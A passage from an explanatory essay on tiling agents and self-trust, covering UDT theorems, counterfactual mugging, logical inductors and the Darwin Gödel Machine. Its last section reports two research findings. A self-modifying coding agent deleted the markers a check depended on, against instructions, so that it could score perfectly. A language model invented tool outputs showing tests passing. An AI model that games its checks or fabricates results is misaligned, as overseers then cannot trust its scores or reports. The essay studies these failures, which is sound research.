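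By then Demski had lost interest in proof-based agents, because probabilistic solutions looked less suspicious to him and he preferred to prove safety properties of a whole system. He also thinks expected utility maximization is a better way to look at how agents behave. He plans to show that the safety properties tile under assumptions as reasonable as he can make them, and then check what happens if the assumptions are slightly false.

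This last argument seems the strongest. A proof with one false premise may establish nothing, whereas an estimate based on a slightly false premise may be only slightly wrong. But an agent that relies on estimates can only expect its successor to do well, not guarantee that it is safe. Some work on proofs has continued, and *Working through a small tiling result* (2025) returns to programs that accept a successor if they can prove it safe.

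### Deciding as if you had not yet looked

Wei Dai proposed updateless decision theory (UDT) in 2009. A UDT agent takes the action it would have wanted to commit to before making its observations, so it should not need to bind its later self. Demski and colleagues knew of no published tiling theorem for UDT and set out to prove one.

The standard illustration is a thought experiment called counterfactual mugging. Omega, a being that can predict you perfectly, tosses a fair coin:

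- If the coin lands heads, Omega asks you for $10.
- If it lands tails, Omega works out whether you would have paid after heads. It gives you $100 if you would have, and nothing otherwise.

If the coin has landed heads, paying just costs you $10, so an agent that updates on what it has seen will refuse. Causal decision theory recommends refusing, as does evidential decision theory, which rates an action by how good it would be to learn that you had taken it. But before the toss, a policy of paying had an expected value of ½ × $100 − ½ × $10 = $45, while a policy of refusing had an expected value of zero, so UDT recommends paying.

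An agent that updates would agree with this calculation if it heard about the game before the toss. If it could edit its own code then, it would turn itself into an agent that pays, so its way of making decisions doesn't tile. A UDT agent would have no reason to change, because it already pays.

Demski's February 2026 essay *coherent care* defends handing over $10 for nothing in return. It discusses the view that the two sides of this dispute are answering different questions, one about which action is right and the other about what sort of agent it is best to be. Demski objects that an agent is essentially a collection of decisions with a common purpose, so it makes little sense to judge each decision alone. He would test a decision procedure by putting it into a problem and seeing how well it does on average, and agents that pay do better on this test. He concedes that UDT has the drawback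 of needing a prior (the probabilities an agent starts with before it observes anything), while the rival theories need only the agent's current beliefs.

Even if refusing is right after heads, an agent that would refuse has a reason to rewrite itself before the toss. A tiling theorem therefore doesn't depend on whether refusing is right.

UDT uses evidence exactly when Omega's predictions depend on it. Demski and colleagues consider a coin that may be biased, with every degree of bias equally likely, and let you watch some practice tosses first. If Omega bases the $100 on what you would do after seeing those tosses, you should use them to estimate the bias, and pay if the chance of heads is below 10/11. If Omega instead considers how likely you would be to pay across all the practice tosses you might have seen, you should pay whatever you saw.

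### One choice at a time, or a whole policy

A policy is a rule that gives an action for every observation an agent might make. Write π for the agent's own policy, and E(π(*o*) = *a*) for the utility the agent expects, according to its prior, if it takes action *a* at observation *o*. Dai's two versions of UDT differ in what they maximize:

- UDT 1.0 considers one observation at a time. At *o*, it picks the action *a* for which E(π(*o*) = *a*) is highest.
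- UDT 1.1 considers every observation at once and picks the complete policy with the highest expected utility.

Dai introduced the second version in 2010 because agents using the first can fail to coordinate with themselves. Suppose you offer an agent a red button and a green button. After it presses one, you erase its memory of the choice, tell it that this is the second time, and offer the buttons again. It gets $10 if it presses green both times, $5 if it presses red both times, and nothing otherwise. The agent knows these rules throughout.

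It should press green both times. But a UDT 1.0 agent treats its other choice as something to predict. If it thinks it will press green the other time with probability *g*, then green is worth 10*g* dollars now and red is worth 5(1 − *g*), so it prefers red whenever *g* is below 1/3. An agent that expects itself to press red will therefore do so both times, confirming its expectation and ending up with $5.

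A UDT 1.1 agent compares the four possible policies and chooses green both times. A UDT 1.0 agent can fail to do this only because it is told which occasion is which. If the two occasions looked the same to it, it would also choose green, because a single decision would settle both.

An agent stuck on red would not tile. If it could press green the first time and also rewrite its code to press green the second time, it would do so, because this would be worth $10. It would in effect change itself into a UDT 1.1 agent.

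### Effective policies and fair problems

To prove results about such rewrites, Demski and colleagues divide actions into ordinary ones and self-modifying ones, which also determine what the agent will do at certain other observations. Every self-modifying action has an ordinary twin that looks the same from outside. For a robot that rewires its own circuits with a soldering iron, the twin is pretending to use the soldering iron.

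Every policy has an effective policy, which produces the same behaviour without any self-modification. You find it as follows:

1. Replace a self-modifying action with its ordinary twin.
2. Wherever that action would have changed the agent's later behaviour, write in the action it would have forced.
3. Repeat until no self-modifying actions remain.

For example, a policy might be "press green the first time and rewrite the second choice to green; press red the second time". The agent never presses red, because the rewrite overrides that choice, so the effective policy is "press green both times".

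Demski and colleagues assume that this procedure always ends and gives a single answer. This excludes problems where two rewrites would force different actions or where rewrites loop forever.

The first main assumption is Policy Fairness, which says that two policies with the same effective policy have the same expected utility. In the button game, this means the agent's payoff depends on which buttons it presses, and it isn't fined for rewriting itself. A fair problem may punish agents for walking east, since any agent could walk in another direction, but not for being written in C++ instead of Python. The assumption also excludes some good reasons for a rewrite. For example, a new program that makes the same choices with less battery power would not count as an improvement.

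### Theorem 1 and why it is too easy

Theorem 1 states that under Policy Fairness, a UDT 1.1 agent never strictly prefers a self-modifying policy. The proof takes three steps:

1. Take any self-modifying policy *p*, and let *q* be its effective policy.
2. Since *q* contains no self-modification, it is its own effective policy. So *p* and *q* have the same effective policy.
3. By Policy Fairness, *p* and *q* have the same expected utility. For every self-modifying policy, there is therefore an ordinary one that is just as good.

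The agent might still modify itself when two policies are tied, but it never has a reason to.

Demski and colleagues don't find this very satisfying, because the agent chooses its actions for every situation in advance, in a single calculation, so it never has to trust a later decision. Even if the agent repeats the calculation each time it acts, it isn't reasoning about its other selves in any significant way.

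No powerful agent could work like this either. A rover with 20 on/off sensors has about a million possible observations. If it has two actions to choose from for each observation, the number of policies has more than 300,000 digits. A real agent has to do some of its thinking when it meets a situation, and an earlier version of the agent won't know the result. UDT 1.0 is closer to this, since it considers one choice while uncertain about the others.

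But UDT 1.0 can get stuck on red, so a tiling theorem for it has to exclude such cases. Theorem 2 excludes them by assuming what Demski and colleagues call Policy Coordination. Under this condition, if a policy is at least as good overall as the agent's own, then each of its actions, taken singly, also looks at least as good as the agent's action at the same observation. Theorem 1's argument then carries over. The effective version of the agent's policy is as good as the policy itself, so each ordinary action in the effective version looks at least as good as any self-modifying action the agent might have chosen. Demski and colleagues reject this too as an explanation of trust, because the agent relies only on a "bold and unjustifiable assumption" that its decisions are good, not on any knowledge of how it makes them.

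### The five assumptions of Theorem 3

Theorem 3 is their attempt to have the agent reason about its own decision procedure. The agent is at observation *o* and is considering a self-modifying action *m*, whose ordinary twin is *m*₀. Two descriptions of what it might do at another observation, *o*′, are important:

- R is the action that UDT 1.0 recommends at *o*′, meaning the action *b* for which E(π(*o*′) = *b*) is highest.
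- J is the second half of the best pair. To find it, look at every combination of an ordinary action *a* at *o* and an action *b* at *o*′, pick the combination for which E(π(*o*) = *a*, π(*o*′) = *b*) is highest, and take its *b*.

An agent can suppose that it will do R without knowing which action R is, just as you can suppose that the tallest person in a room is a doctor without knowing who that is. Below, P is the agent's probability for a statement, and "max" is the highest value over all ordinary actions *a* at *o* and, where *b* appears, over all actions *b* at *o*′.

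1. **Limited Self-Modification.** The action *m* changes what the agent does at exactly one other observation, *o*′, and forces it to take a particular ordinary action *f* there. In symbols, *m* sets π(*o*′) = *f*.

2. **Fine-Grained Fairness.** Taking *m* is worth the same as taking its twin and doing *f* at *o*′ anyway:
E(π(*o*) = *m*) = E(π(*o*) = *m*₀, π(*o*′) = *f*)

3. **Faith in Joint Argmax.** If the agent supposes that it will do J, without necessarily knowing what J is, it expects at least as much as it would from the best specific pair of actions:
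max E(π(*o*) = *a*, π(*o*′) = J) ≥ max E(π(*o*) = *a*, π(*o*′) = *b*)

4. **Action Coordination.** The agent is certain that the best action at *o*′ considered alone is also the second half of the best pair:
P(R = J) = 1

5. **Knowledge of Decision Procedure.** The agent is certain that it will follow UDT 1.0 at *o*′:
P(π(*o*′) = R) = 1

("Argmax" is the mathematical term for the option that achieves the highest value. The third assumption also covers cases in which the agent has fewer actions to choose from at *o*, but the proof uses only the case given here.)

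The theorem states that under these assumptions, a UDT 1.0 agent never strictly prefers a self-modifying action. The proof is a chain that starts with the value of *m* and ends with the value of the best ordinary action:

1. E(π(*o*) = *m*) = E(π(*o*) = *m*₀, π(*o*′) = *f*), by Fine-Grained Fairness.
2. This is at most max E(π(*o*) = *a*, π(*o*′) = *b*), because *m*₀ and *f* are one of the pairs.
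3. This is at most max E(π(*o*) = *a*, π(*o*′) = J), by Faith in Joint Argmax.
4. This equals max E(π(*o*) = *a*, π(*o*′) = R), because the agent is certain that J and R are the same action.
5. This equals max E(π(*o*) = *a*), because the agent is already certain that it will do R, so supposing it changes nothing.

Hence *m* is worth no more than the best ordinary action.

### The theorem in the button game

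The button game has two observations, "this is the first time" and "this is the second time", and two ordinary actions at each. Let *m* be to press green the first time and rewrite the second choice to green. Its twin is to press green and leave the code alone. (Erasing the agent's memory does not undo the rewrite.)

Suppose first that the agent expects to press green both times.

1. By Fine-Grained Fairness, *m* is worth the same as pressing green twice, which is $10.
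2. No pair of ordinary actions is worth more than $10.
3. The best pair is green and green, so J is green. The agent knows this, so it expects $10 from pressing green now and doing J the second time.
4. Because the agent expects to press green the first time, green is also the better second choice considered alone. So R is green as well.
5. The agent knows that it will do R. It therefore expects $10 from simply pressing green now, and the rewrite would gain it nothing.

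Now suppose the agent expects to press red both times. The best pair is still green and green, so J is green. But considered alone, red is the better choice for the second press, so R is red and Action Coordination fails. To this agent, green is worth nothing now, red is worth $5 and the rewrite is worth $10, so it is right to want to modify itself.

An earlier version of the theorem, in an appendix to Demski and colleagues' paper, requires stricter coordination. Learning what the agent does at one observation must never change which action is best at the other. The button game always violates this condition, because an agent that knew it had pressed red the first time should press red again. The main version can handle the game as long as the agent expects the better outcome.

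### Knowing the value without knowing the action

Demski and colleagues say that Theorem 3 respects Vinge's principle. The agent doesn't have to know which actions it will take later, only that they will be the ones UDT 1.0 recommends. The proof also relies on this knowledge, which makes the theorem a better account of self-trust than the first two.

Demski and colleagues are uneasy about Faith in Joint Argmax, however. It requires the agent's estimate for "whatever turns out best" to be at least as high as its estimate for the action that really is best. This is stronger than believing that its later self will pick the best action available, which an agent could reasonably do. The agent must therefore know how good its later action will be, or overestimate it. They call this "almost a violation of the Vingean Principle".

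The button game shows how much this demands. Suppose the agent is certain that it will follow UDT 1.0 the second time and that the result will be the second half of the best pair, but it hasn't worked out which button that is and gives green a probability of 60%. Pressing green now is worth 0.6 × $10 = $6, and pressing red is worth 0.4 × $5 = $2. The rewrite is worth $10, which is $4 more than pressing green, so the agent prefers it even though its later self would have pressed green anyway.

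The agent's estimate for pressing green now is an average of $10 and $0, weighted by the probability it assigns to each second choice. This average is $10 only if the agent is certain that it will press green the second time, so in this game it must be able to predict its second action.

The same is true of any problem in which one later action is strictly best, provided the agent's probabilities are coherent. By the last two assumptions, the agent is certain that it will do J, so its estimate for the best first action is an average over the later actions it might take. That average can equal the highest value only if all the weight is on actions with that value, so the agent can be unsure about its later choice only when several actions are tied for best. "Almost" therefore seems generous. The theorem leaves room for real uncertainty about the later choice only if the agent's probabilities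 are incoherent, as they may be if it hasn't had time to think everything through. But then it is unclear why its estimates should satisfy the other assumptions exactly.

An agent that is certain to press green would have to divide by a probability of zero to work out what pressing red is worth. Demski discusses the same problem for evidential decision theory in *coherent care*. One remedy is for the agent to take every action with at least some small probability. But if the agent had a 1% chance of pressing red the second time, pressing green now would be worth $9.90, while a rewrite that is sure to work would be worth $10.

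*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* shows that the proof doesn't magnify such errors. A shortfall in the third assumption adds an error of the same size to the conclusion. When the agent gives green a probability of 60%, its estimate falls $4 short of the maximum, and by its own estimate it would gain exactly $4 from the rewrite.

### What kind of successor the agent can consider

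The limits on self-modification are severe, as Demski and colleagues acknowledge. A rewrite can only set a particular action for one later choice, and it always succeeds. The agent can't replace its whole decision procedure, make two changes at once, or install a program that modifies itself further.

They think it should be possible to relax these limits considerably, though probably not to remove them, especially for agents that learn from experience. A rewrite that permanently changes an agent has consequences that continue forever, so the agent will never have seen them all and can't learn from experience how good the rewrite is.

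In a comment on *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, Demski says the central difficulty of tiling is trusting something at least as intelligent as yourself. Theorem 3 captures rather little of this. The only alternative to the agent's own later choice is a fixed action, so the agent never considers a successor that thinks better than it does. The later self has no better judgement either, because a UDT agent uses the same prior for every decision. The agent therefore only has to trust how its later self will use that prior, whereas in the logical induction results an agent had to judge whether its later beliefs would deserve trust.

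Eisenstat's theorem had a similar restriction, since it compared the agent's judgement with a timetable simple enough to run in advance. But that agent's confidence came partly from experience, because its inductor learned to make good estimates over time, whereas in *Understanding Trust* it comes from the assumptions. The new theorem has the advantage that it doesn't have to use causal decision theory, so it can cover problems in which somebody predicts what the agent will do.

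Another weakness is that the agent must know its own expectations exactly. R and J are defined by what the agent expects, and the fourth and fifth assumptions require it to be certain of statements about them, so some of its expectations are about its own expectations. Demski and colleagues suggest using the 2013 framework of Christiano and colleagues, in which an agent knows its own probabilities only to within a small margin. Such an agent might not be able to tell which of two almost equally good later actions its rule would recommend, and the exact equalities in the proof would have to become approximate. The framework also can't run on a real computer, so the improved theorem would still be unrealistic. Demski and colleagues describe all their results as mathematical sketches, and think a realistic theorem will have to deal directly with agents that haven't finished thinking.

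### Does this solve the Löbian obstacle?

Theorem 3 avoids the Löbian obstacle but doesn't solve it. A UDT agent compares expected utilities, so it never has to infer that a statement is true from the fact that its successor will have proved it. Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for such probabilistic reasoning. Theorem 3 doesn't help a rover that may act only on proofs in ZFC, and such a rover still can't approve a successor with the same restriction.

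The UDT agent still needs an assumption in place of the reflection principle, and Faith in Joint Argmax is that assumption. The old rover needed the reflection principle to get from "the new rover will have a proof that its action is good" to "its action will be good". Faith in Joint Argmax lets the UDT agent assume that if its later action is the one that comes out best, it will be worth as much as the best one. Löb's theorem prevents a consistent agent from having the rover's principle, but it doesn't rule out Faith in Joint Argmax. However, Demski and colleagues don't derive the assumption from anything about how the agent reasons, so the main difficulty is now that the agent may have no good grounds for it.

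Faith in Joint Argmax also doesn't rule out procrastination, because it allows an agent to overestimate its later choices. The agent in the procrastination paradox could still rate waiting as highly as pressing at every step, if it were confident enough in its later selves. The theorem shows only that an agent doesn't want to rewrite itself, which could be true of an agent that never presses the button.

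## Tiling by agents with limited computation

Theorem 3 assumes that the agent knows its own estimates exactly. A real agent has to act before it has finished thinking, and logical inductors are the best-developed model of such an agent's beliefs. The obvious next step is to run UDT on a logical inductor's prices, but UDT's prior and observations are then hard to define.

### A prior that has had no time to think

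UDT evaluates every action with the agent's prior, but a logical inductor's first prices can be almost anything. Suppose that by day 500 a rover has finished a long calculation showing that the northern route is safe. A UDT rover goes north only if its day-1 beliefs favour committing to go north when the calculation comes out this way. A sensible prior would favour that commitment, because it would link the calculation's result to the route's safety. But on day 1 the inductor may price "the calculation favours the north, and the north is deadly" at 60 cents, because no trader has had time to correct it. The rover would then ignore a correct result because of its uninformed day-1 beliefs.

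If the rover used its latest beliefs instead, it would lose the advantage of UDT. Suppose Omega plays counterfactual mugging with a distant digit of pi instead of a coin. An agent that calculates the digit before deciding will refuse to pay if the digit is the losing one. Before the calculation, it would want to turn itself into an agent that pays.

*Open-Minded Updatelessness*, a LessWrong reference entry that Demski last edited in May 2026, describes a compromise in which an agent changes some of its probabilities without fully updating on its evidence, though the hard part is deciding which changes to allow.

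### Ten heads in a row

Demski and colleagues think UDT itself points to an answer. They illustrate it with their version of counterfactual mugging, in which you first watch practice tosses of a coin whose bias is equally likely to be any value.

If the chance of heads is *h*, paying is worthwhile when 100(1 − *h*) is more than 10*h*, or when *h* is below 10/11. After *n* practice tosses that all land heads, the chance of another head is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). This chance is exactly 10/11 after nine heads and 11/12, just above the threshold, after ten.

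Now consider a policy of paying after ten heads out of ten. You will see ten heads with probability 1/11, since every number of heads from zero to ten is equally likely. The policy therefore costs 1/11 × 11/12 × $10 on average, or about 83 cents. What it earns depends on how Omega makes its prediction:

- In Version A, Omega considers what you would do after the practice tosses you really saw. The policy earns money only if ten heads are followed by a tail, which is worth 1/11 × 1/12 × $100, or about 76 cents. You should refuse.
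- In Version B, Omega adds up the probability that you would pay across all the practice tosses you might have seen, and gives you the $100 with that probability. The policy raises this probability by 1/11 whatever you saw, and the final toss lands tails half the time. That is worth 1/11 × 1/2 × $100, or about $4.55. You should pay.

The prior and the evidence are the same in both versions. In Version A, your policy for ten heads doesn't affect what happens after any other practice results, so UDT chooses the same action as an agent that updates. In Version B, most of the money from that policy comes after other practice results, so UDT ignores the bias you have observed.

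To generalize this, write φ for a commitment about what to do after one particular observation. The expected utility of φ is a sum over all the observations *o* the agent might make:

E(φ) = Σ P(*o* | φ) × E(φ, *o*)

If φ hardly changes the probabilities of the observations or the expected utility after observations other than the one the agent made, only one term matters and the agent behaves as if it had updated. Demski and colleagues summarize this by saying that UDT updates unless it thinks it has a good reason not to. Wei Dai noticed similar conditions in 2009.

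Demski and colleagues would like a limited agent to treat the results of its own thinking in the same way. The rover would then use its calculation about the northern route, because nobody is rewarding it for what it would have done if the calculation had come out differently. This could make a bad prior much less harmful. But the prior also has to imply that the other outcomes of the calculation are unaffected, and an arbitrary prior may get that wrong too. They do not yet know how to get this result, partly because it isn't clear what counts as an observation when the new information comes from thinking.

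### When thinking counts as observing

A rover with limited computing power can change its mind about a photograph by thinking for another minute, whereas one with unlimited power would draw every conclusion at once. The limited rover's beliefs depend on how far its reasoning has got as well as on what its camera has recorded. Demski and colleagues therefore replace observations with complete belief states, so a policy gives an action for every list of prices the inductor might arrive at.

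But these lists are too large for the inductor to price. On any day it prices only finitely many sentences, and a sentence stating all those prices is far longer than any sentence it prices that day. If the inductor prices a thousand sentences to the nearest cent, there are 101^1000 possible lists, a number with about 2,000 digits, and UDT has to weigh every list by its probability.

Sam Eisenstat's Bayesian logical induction, which Demski and colleagues outline in an appendix, gets round this by making use of sentences that the market doesn't price. Call a sentence small if traders can buy or sell it that day, and large otherwise. Traders can't exploit the prices of large sentences, so one can set these prices freely:

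1. Start with an inductor whose prices already obey the basic laws of probability each day. For example, the price of "A or B" is the sum of the prices of A and B if the two logically exclude each other.
2. Round the prices so that only finitely many lists are possible each day. The rounding must become finer quickly enough to keep traders from exploiting it.
3. Conditional on a later day's price list being Q, give each sentence the price it has in Q. If you suppose lists for several days, the latest one counts.
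4. Choose probabilities for tomorrow's possible lists so that each sentence's price today is the average of its prices in those lists, weighted by their probabilities.

Suppose "route 500 is safe" costs 50 cents today and will cost either 80 or 20 cents tomorrow. Step 4 gives each possibility a probability of one half. If the price on tomorrow's list is 80 cents, the inductor had already assigned that price conditional on that list. This is a Bayesian update, in which an agent adopts the probabilities it previously held conditional on what it has now learned. Here, it has learned the new price list, so UDT can treat that list as an observation.

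The rules also permit a useless solution, in which the inductor assigns probability 1 to tomorrow's list being the same as today's. Step 4 then holds, because the price of "route 500 is safe" is 50 cents today and 50 cents in the only list with any probability. The price could still move to 80 cents, an outcome to which the inductor gave probability 0. A UDT agent with these beliefs would plan for only one belief state.

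The inductor's prices for small sentences would eventually reflect that prices change, so its large and small beliefs would disagree. Demski and colleagues conclude that the construction needs further conditions. They also suggest a version without rounding, which replaces "tomorrow's list is Q" with "tomorrow's list is very close to Q". That version doesn't seem to rule out the useless solution either.

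### Two conditions on large beliefs

To choose an action, a UDT agent has to work out what would follow if it drove whenever its price list was Q. This is a question about a large sentence, so the agent has to extend what it has learned from small ones. Martín Soto and Demski looked for suitable conditions in *Logically Updateless Decision-Making* (2023). They found enough to define a version of UDT, but Demski and colleagues say it was not very good and did not lead to a tiling theorem. Soto came to doubt that there is any fully satisfactory way of being updateless.

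Demski and colleagues propose two conditions related to that work:

- **Real-value coherence.** Estimates of different quantities should fit together. If the rover expects to use 3 units of energy in the morning and 4 in the afternoon, it should expect to use 7 in total.
- **Universal instantiation.** An agent should believe each instance of a general claim at least as strongly as the claim itself, even if the instance is a large sentence. If the rover is 95% sure that driving into a crater would destroy it whatever its price list, it should be at least 95% sure of this for the particular list Q.

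The second condition, which Soto suggested, would let the rover apply an ordinary lesson about craters to belief states it has never been in.

Much of this is still conjecture. Eisenstat's construction is a sketch that does not specify how fast the rounding has to improve. Demski and colleagues conjecture that some version of the two conditions would let UDT 1.0 work for a limited agent, and hope this would lead to tiling theorems that are "more realistic (if still woefully unrealistic)".

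### Actions that might disrupt the agent

Demski's follow-up paper, *Communication & Trust* (2025), improves a different part of the model. In *Understanding Trust*, only special self-modifying actions change the agent, and they always work. In the new paper, the agent assigns every action some probability of disrupting its computation.

This is closer to the situation of a physical machine. A rover may accidentally modify itself by driving over a rock and shaking a memory chip loose, or it may try to replace the chip and fail, leaving its program unchanged. The earlier model allows for neither case. Demski, who contributed the paper to the 2025 meeting of ILIAD, an alignment conference, describes it as an incremental improvement.

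### Learning in place of omniscience

Faith in Joint Argmax is the most demanding assumption in Theorem 3, because it requires the agent to know how good its later choice will be. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* tries to show that an agent could come to satisfy the assumption through experience. Ed, a mathematics PhD student who gives no surname, published the article on a personal website with no mention of review.

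The proof of Theorem 3 uses Faith in Joint Argmax only once, so an error in that assumption produces an error no larger than itself in the conclusion. When the agent considers rewrites of several different later choices, the error in the conclusion is at most the largest of the assumption's errors across those choices.

Theorem 3 also requires certainty that the agent will follow UDT and that its separate choices will fit together. Ed shows that doubt about either adds to the error in a similar way. Suppose utilities lie between 0 and 1, and two descriptions of the agent's later choice normally refer to the same action. If the agent assigns a 2% chance that they differ when it supposes the first description, and a 3% chance when it supposes the second, then swapping one for the other raises its estimate by at most 0.05.

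To show that the errors shrink, Ed turns to a learning agent that Caspar Oesterheld, Demski and Vincent Conitzer introduced in 2023, the boundedly rational inductive agent. It faces the same kind of decision again and again and considers hypotheses that each recommend an action and promise a reward. Ed has each hypothesis recommend a pair of actions, one for each of two observations:

1. Suppose the best pair is worth 0.9 on average. A hypothesis that recommends this pair and promises 0.89 will keep passing its tests.
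2. The agent may expect less than a hypothesis promises only if the hypothesis keeps failing. So from some point on, it expects at least 0.89.
3. The agent may not overestimate its rewards in the long run, so its average reward must also reach at least 0.89.
4. The same argument works for 0.899, 0.8999 and so on. The average amount by which the agent falls short of 0.9 therefore shrinks to zero.

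An agent's average loss can approach zero even if it keeps making mistakes forever. An agent that loses $4 on days 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on loses an average of 4 cents a day over the first 10,000 days and 0.4 cents a day over the first million, so a low average doesn't rule out a $4 loss on any given day.

The argument also has a gap. These four steps limit what the agent loses by choosing badly, but Faith in Joint Argmax concerns how well the agent can judge its later choice in advance. In the button game, the agent that was only 60% sure of pressing green preferred the rewrite, even though its later self would have chosen correctly. An agent that has watched itself press green a thousand times will probably expect to do so again, and Ed has other results about this kind of learning. But the article treats the two errors as the same quantity and doesn't derive one from the other.

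### A better action that looks worse

Even an agent with accurate estimates may not tile. Ed gives an example with four values, which we can turn into a rover's choices for the morning and afternoon:

| | Survey in the afternoon | Rest in the afternoon |
|---|---|---|
| **Drive in the morning** | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| **Park in the morning** | 0.8 | 0.1 |

Driving is better than parking by 0.1 whatever the rover does in the afternoon. But suppose the rover believes that it will rest if it drives and survey if it parks. It then values driving at 0.2 and parking at 0.8, so it parks. Since it never drives, it never finds out whether it would have rested.

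This rover has a reason to modify itself, because driving now and rewriting its code so that it surveys in the afternoon would be worth 0.9, more than the 0.8 it expects from parking.

The problem disappears if the rover's morning choice tells it nothing about its afternoon choice. If it gives surveying a probability of *q* either way, driving is worth 0.2 + 0.7*q* and parking 0.1 + 0.7*q*, so driving always wins. Ed's first tiling result for learning agents assumes this independence, along with several other conditions:

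- One morning action is strictly better than the others whatever happens in the afternoon.
- The action that is really best is not a self-modification.
- Rewrites are as limited, and the problem as fair, as in Theorem 3.
- The agent learns the true values of its options and which of them are better than others.

The second condition comes close to assuming the conclusion, because an agent with accurate estimates has no reason to modify itself if the best action is never a self-modification. The result adds that the agent's estimates become accurate enough on average.

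Ed offers two ways to do without independence. The first requires the rover's actual morning action to be the best one for every possible afternoon action. The rover can check this against its own estimates, and in the example the check fails because parking is never best. The guarantee then covers only the cases that pass, which may leave out the best plan available. It still assumes that the best action is not a self-modification.

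The second way is to make the agent explore. The rover commits to trying all four combinations infinitely often, but on a shrinking proportion of days. It then discovers that driving and surveying brings 0.9. It never has to try the rewrite, because by the fairness assumption the rewrite is worth the same as driving and surveying without it. No rewrite can be worth more than the best combination in the table, and the rover earns almost that much on average, so in the long run it expects no average gain from modifying itself.

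This is the most convincing of Ed's results because it doesn't assume independence, or that the best action is something other than a self-modification. But it requires the rover to face the same decision endlessly, and each combination's average reward to stay constant. The first condition fails if the rover tries a combination that includes driving off a cliff, because it can't face the decision again.

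Ed's agent also avoids the problem of the arbitrary prior, because in each round it chooses its whole policy using that round's beliefs instead of going back to the prior. It can still coordinate its morning and afternoon choices, but it no longer keeps commitments it would have wanted to make before learning what it now knows. In the version of counterfactual mugging with a digit of pi, it would refuse to pay if it already knew the digit.

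All the results concern a single inductor that may fix one of its later actions. A successor with its own inductor would have different prices, and Ed leaves this case open. One suggestion, drawing on *Communication & Trust*, is that the parent could tell its successor which comparisons it has to get right, without trying to predict what the successor will do.

### Which decision problems are fair tests?

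In February 2026 Demski was planning another tiling theorem but was having trouble choosing an achievable next step. He wanted it to cover agents whose concepts change as they learn, because he thinks this matters for trust between humans and AI systems. A person and an AI system may not divide the world into the same possibilities, so it is hard to say what prior they could share. One option he considered was letting the prior change along with the agent's other beliefs, which would be a form of open-minded updatelessness.

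Demski also tried to specify more precisely which problems a decision theory should handle. He defines a decision problem as a process that takes in a decision procedure and produces an outcome. The process can query what the procedure would do in various situations, including imaginary ones, but it can't read the procedure's code, and this restriction builds in a kind of fairness.

Demski adds a condition he calls observation calibration. For any observation the agent could really receive, the probabilities in the problem must match what happens when that agent is put into the problem. A problem can meet this condition for one decision procedure but not another.

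A variant of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes passes the test. The small box always contains money. Omega fills the large box only if it predicts that you would leave the small one on seeing the large one full. An agent that would take both boxes never actually sees the large box full, because Omega only imagines showing it that, while an agent that would leave the small box sees exactly what the problem describes. Both can take part without false beliefs about what they actually observe, and the second ends up with more money.

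The premises of the smoking lesion problem can't all hold for agents that follow causal decision theory. In the problem, smoking is harmless, but a genetic lesion causes both cancer and a tendency to smoke, so smokers get cancer more often. An agent that enjoys smoking must decide whether to smoke. Causal decision theory always recommends smoking, so all agents that follow it smoke, with or without the lesion. For them, smoking is not evidence of cancer. An agent told otherwise has been misinformed, and Demski thinks its choice shouldn't count against the theory.

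UDT does well on problems that pass this test if it has the right prior for each one. Demski concedes that needing a prior is a drawback and asks which mathematical truths the prior should include. An agent whose prior includes a digit of pi will treat that digit as settled and refuse to pay when Omega bets on it. But if the prior includes hardly any mathematics, the agent is left with the arbitrary early beliefs of a logical inductor.

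Demski doesn't think real agents will be calibrated from the start. He would drop the calibration requirement only if he could replace it with a guarantee about what an agent learns, including about its own behaviour. According to MATS, his current model of trust between two inductors leaves updatelessness aside.

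## Self-improving programs that test or prove each change

Programmers have already built systems that rewrite their own code without a tiling theorem. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, describe one that judges each rewrite by how well the new version does on programming tasks, rather than requiring a proof that it is an improvement, as the Gödel machine does. They think such a proof is impossible in practice for most changes. Even an apparently useful addition, such as a tool for running tests, can confuse a program that writes software if the tool was designed for a different setup.

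### Selecting programs by their scores

The Darwin Gödel Machine starts with one coding agent, a simple Python program that lets a language model run commands and edit files. An agent can change its own tools, instructions and working methods, but not the language model. Each round has four steps:

1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. It favours high scorers with few offspring, but every agent has some chance.
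2. The parent analyses the records of its own tests, proposes a new feature and adds it to its code, which produces a new agent.
3. The system tests the new agent on ten tasks and, if it can still edit code, on more. On SWE-bench, a set of problems in existing Python projects, the best agents face 200 tasks.
4. Every new agent that runs and can still edit code joins the archive, even if it scores below its parent.

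A Gödel machine would reject any rewrite that it couldn't prove useful. The Darwin Gödel Machine keeps poor agents because their descendants may be better. Scores fell twice in the lineage that led to its best SWE-bench agent.

After 80 rounds, which took about two weeks, the best agent solved 50% of the SWE-bench tasks, compared with 20% for the first. One useful change replaced a tool that overwrote whole files with one that swaps a single passage for another. Zhang and colleagues also ran versions of the system with parts removed, using both SWE-bench and 50 tasks from Polyglot, a benchmark in several programming languages:

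| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Complete system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Starting agent writes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Best agent so far is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Latest working agent is always the parent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

When the starting agent wrote every change, the SWE-bench score still rose by 19 points. Letting improved agents write the changes added another 11, so self-modification in the strict sense accounts for a little over a third of the gain. The archive of earlier versions mattered more. Without it, the system always built on its latest version, could not return to an earlier one after a bad change, and barely improved.

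The 38% on Polyglot also overstates the best agent's ability, because the system used those 50 tasks to choose its agents, and choosing the best of many agents by a short test partly rewards luck. The best agent scored 30.7% on the full benchmark, while the starting agent scored about the same there as on the 50 tasks.

### The agent that removed the markers

In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues used the system to fix a fault in the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When its input grew very long, the model sometimes wrote a command with invented results. In one case, the invented results showed six tests passing, though the model had not run any.

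To detect imitated tool use, the agent's code put special markers in the record whenever the model really used a tool. Markers in the model's own text meant it was imitating a tool. Agents could score up to 2 points, one for avoiding such imitations and one for really using tools throughout.

Over 150 rounds, the system produced an agent that scored 1.67 without cheating, partly by deleting invented results from the text. Another agent scored a perfect 2 after only two changes. It had removed the markers the check relied on, despite instructions to leave them alone, so the check could not detect the fault that remained.

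The agents couldn't see the checking code, and Zhang and colleagues found that cheating was more common when they could. But hiding the code was not enough to prevent cheating, because the agents controlled the records the check relied on. Anyone reading the changed code could see the cheating, but a system that used only the scores would have ranked the cheating version first.

### What a test shows about a successor

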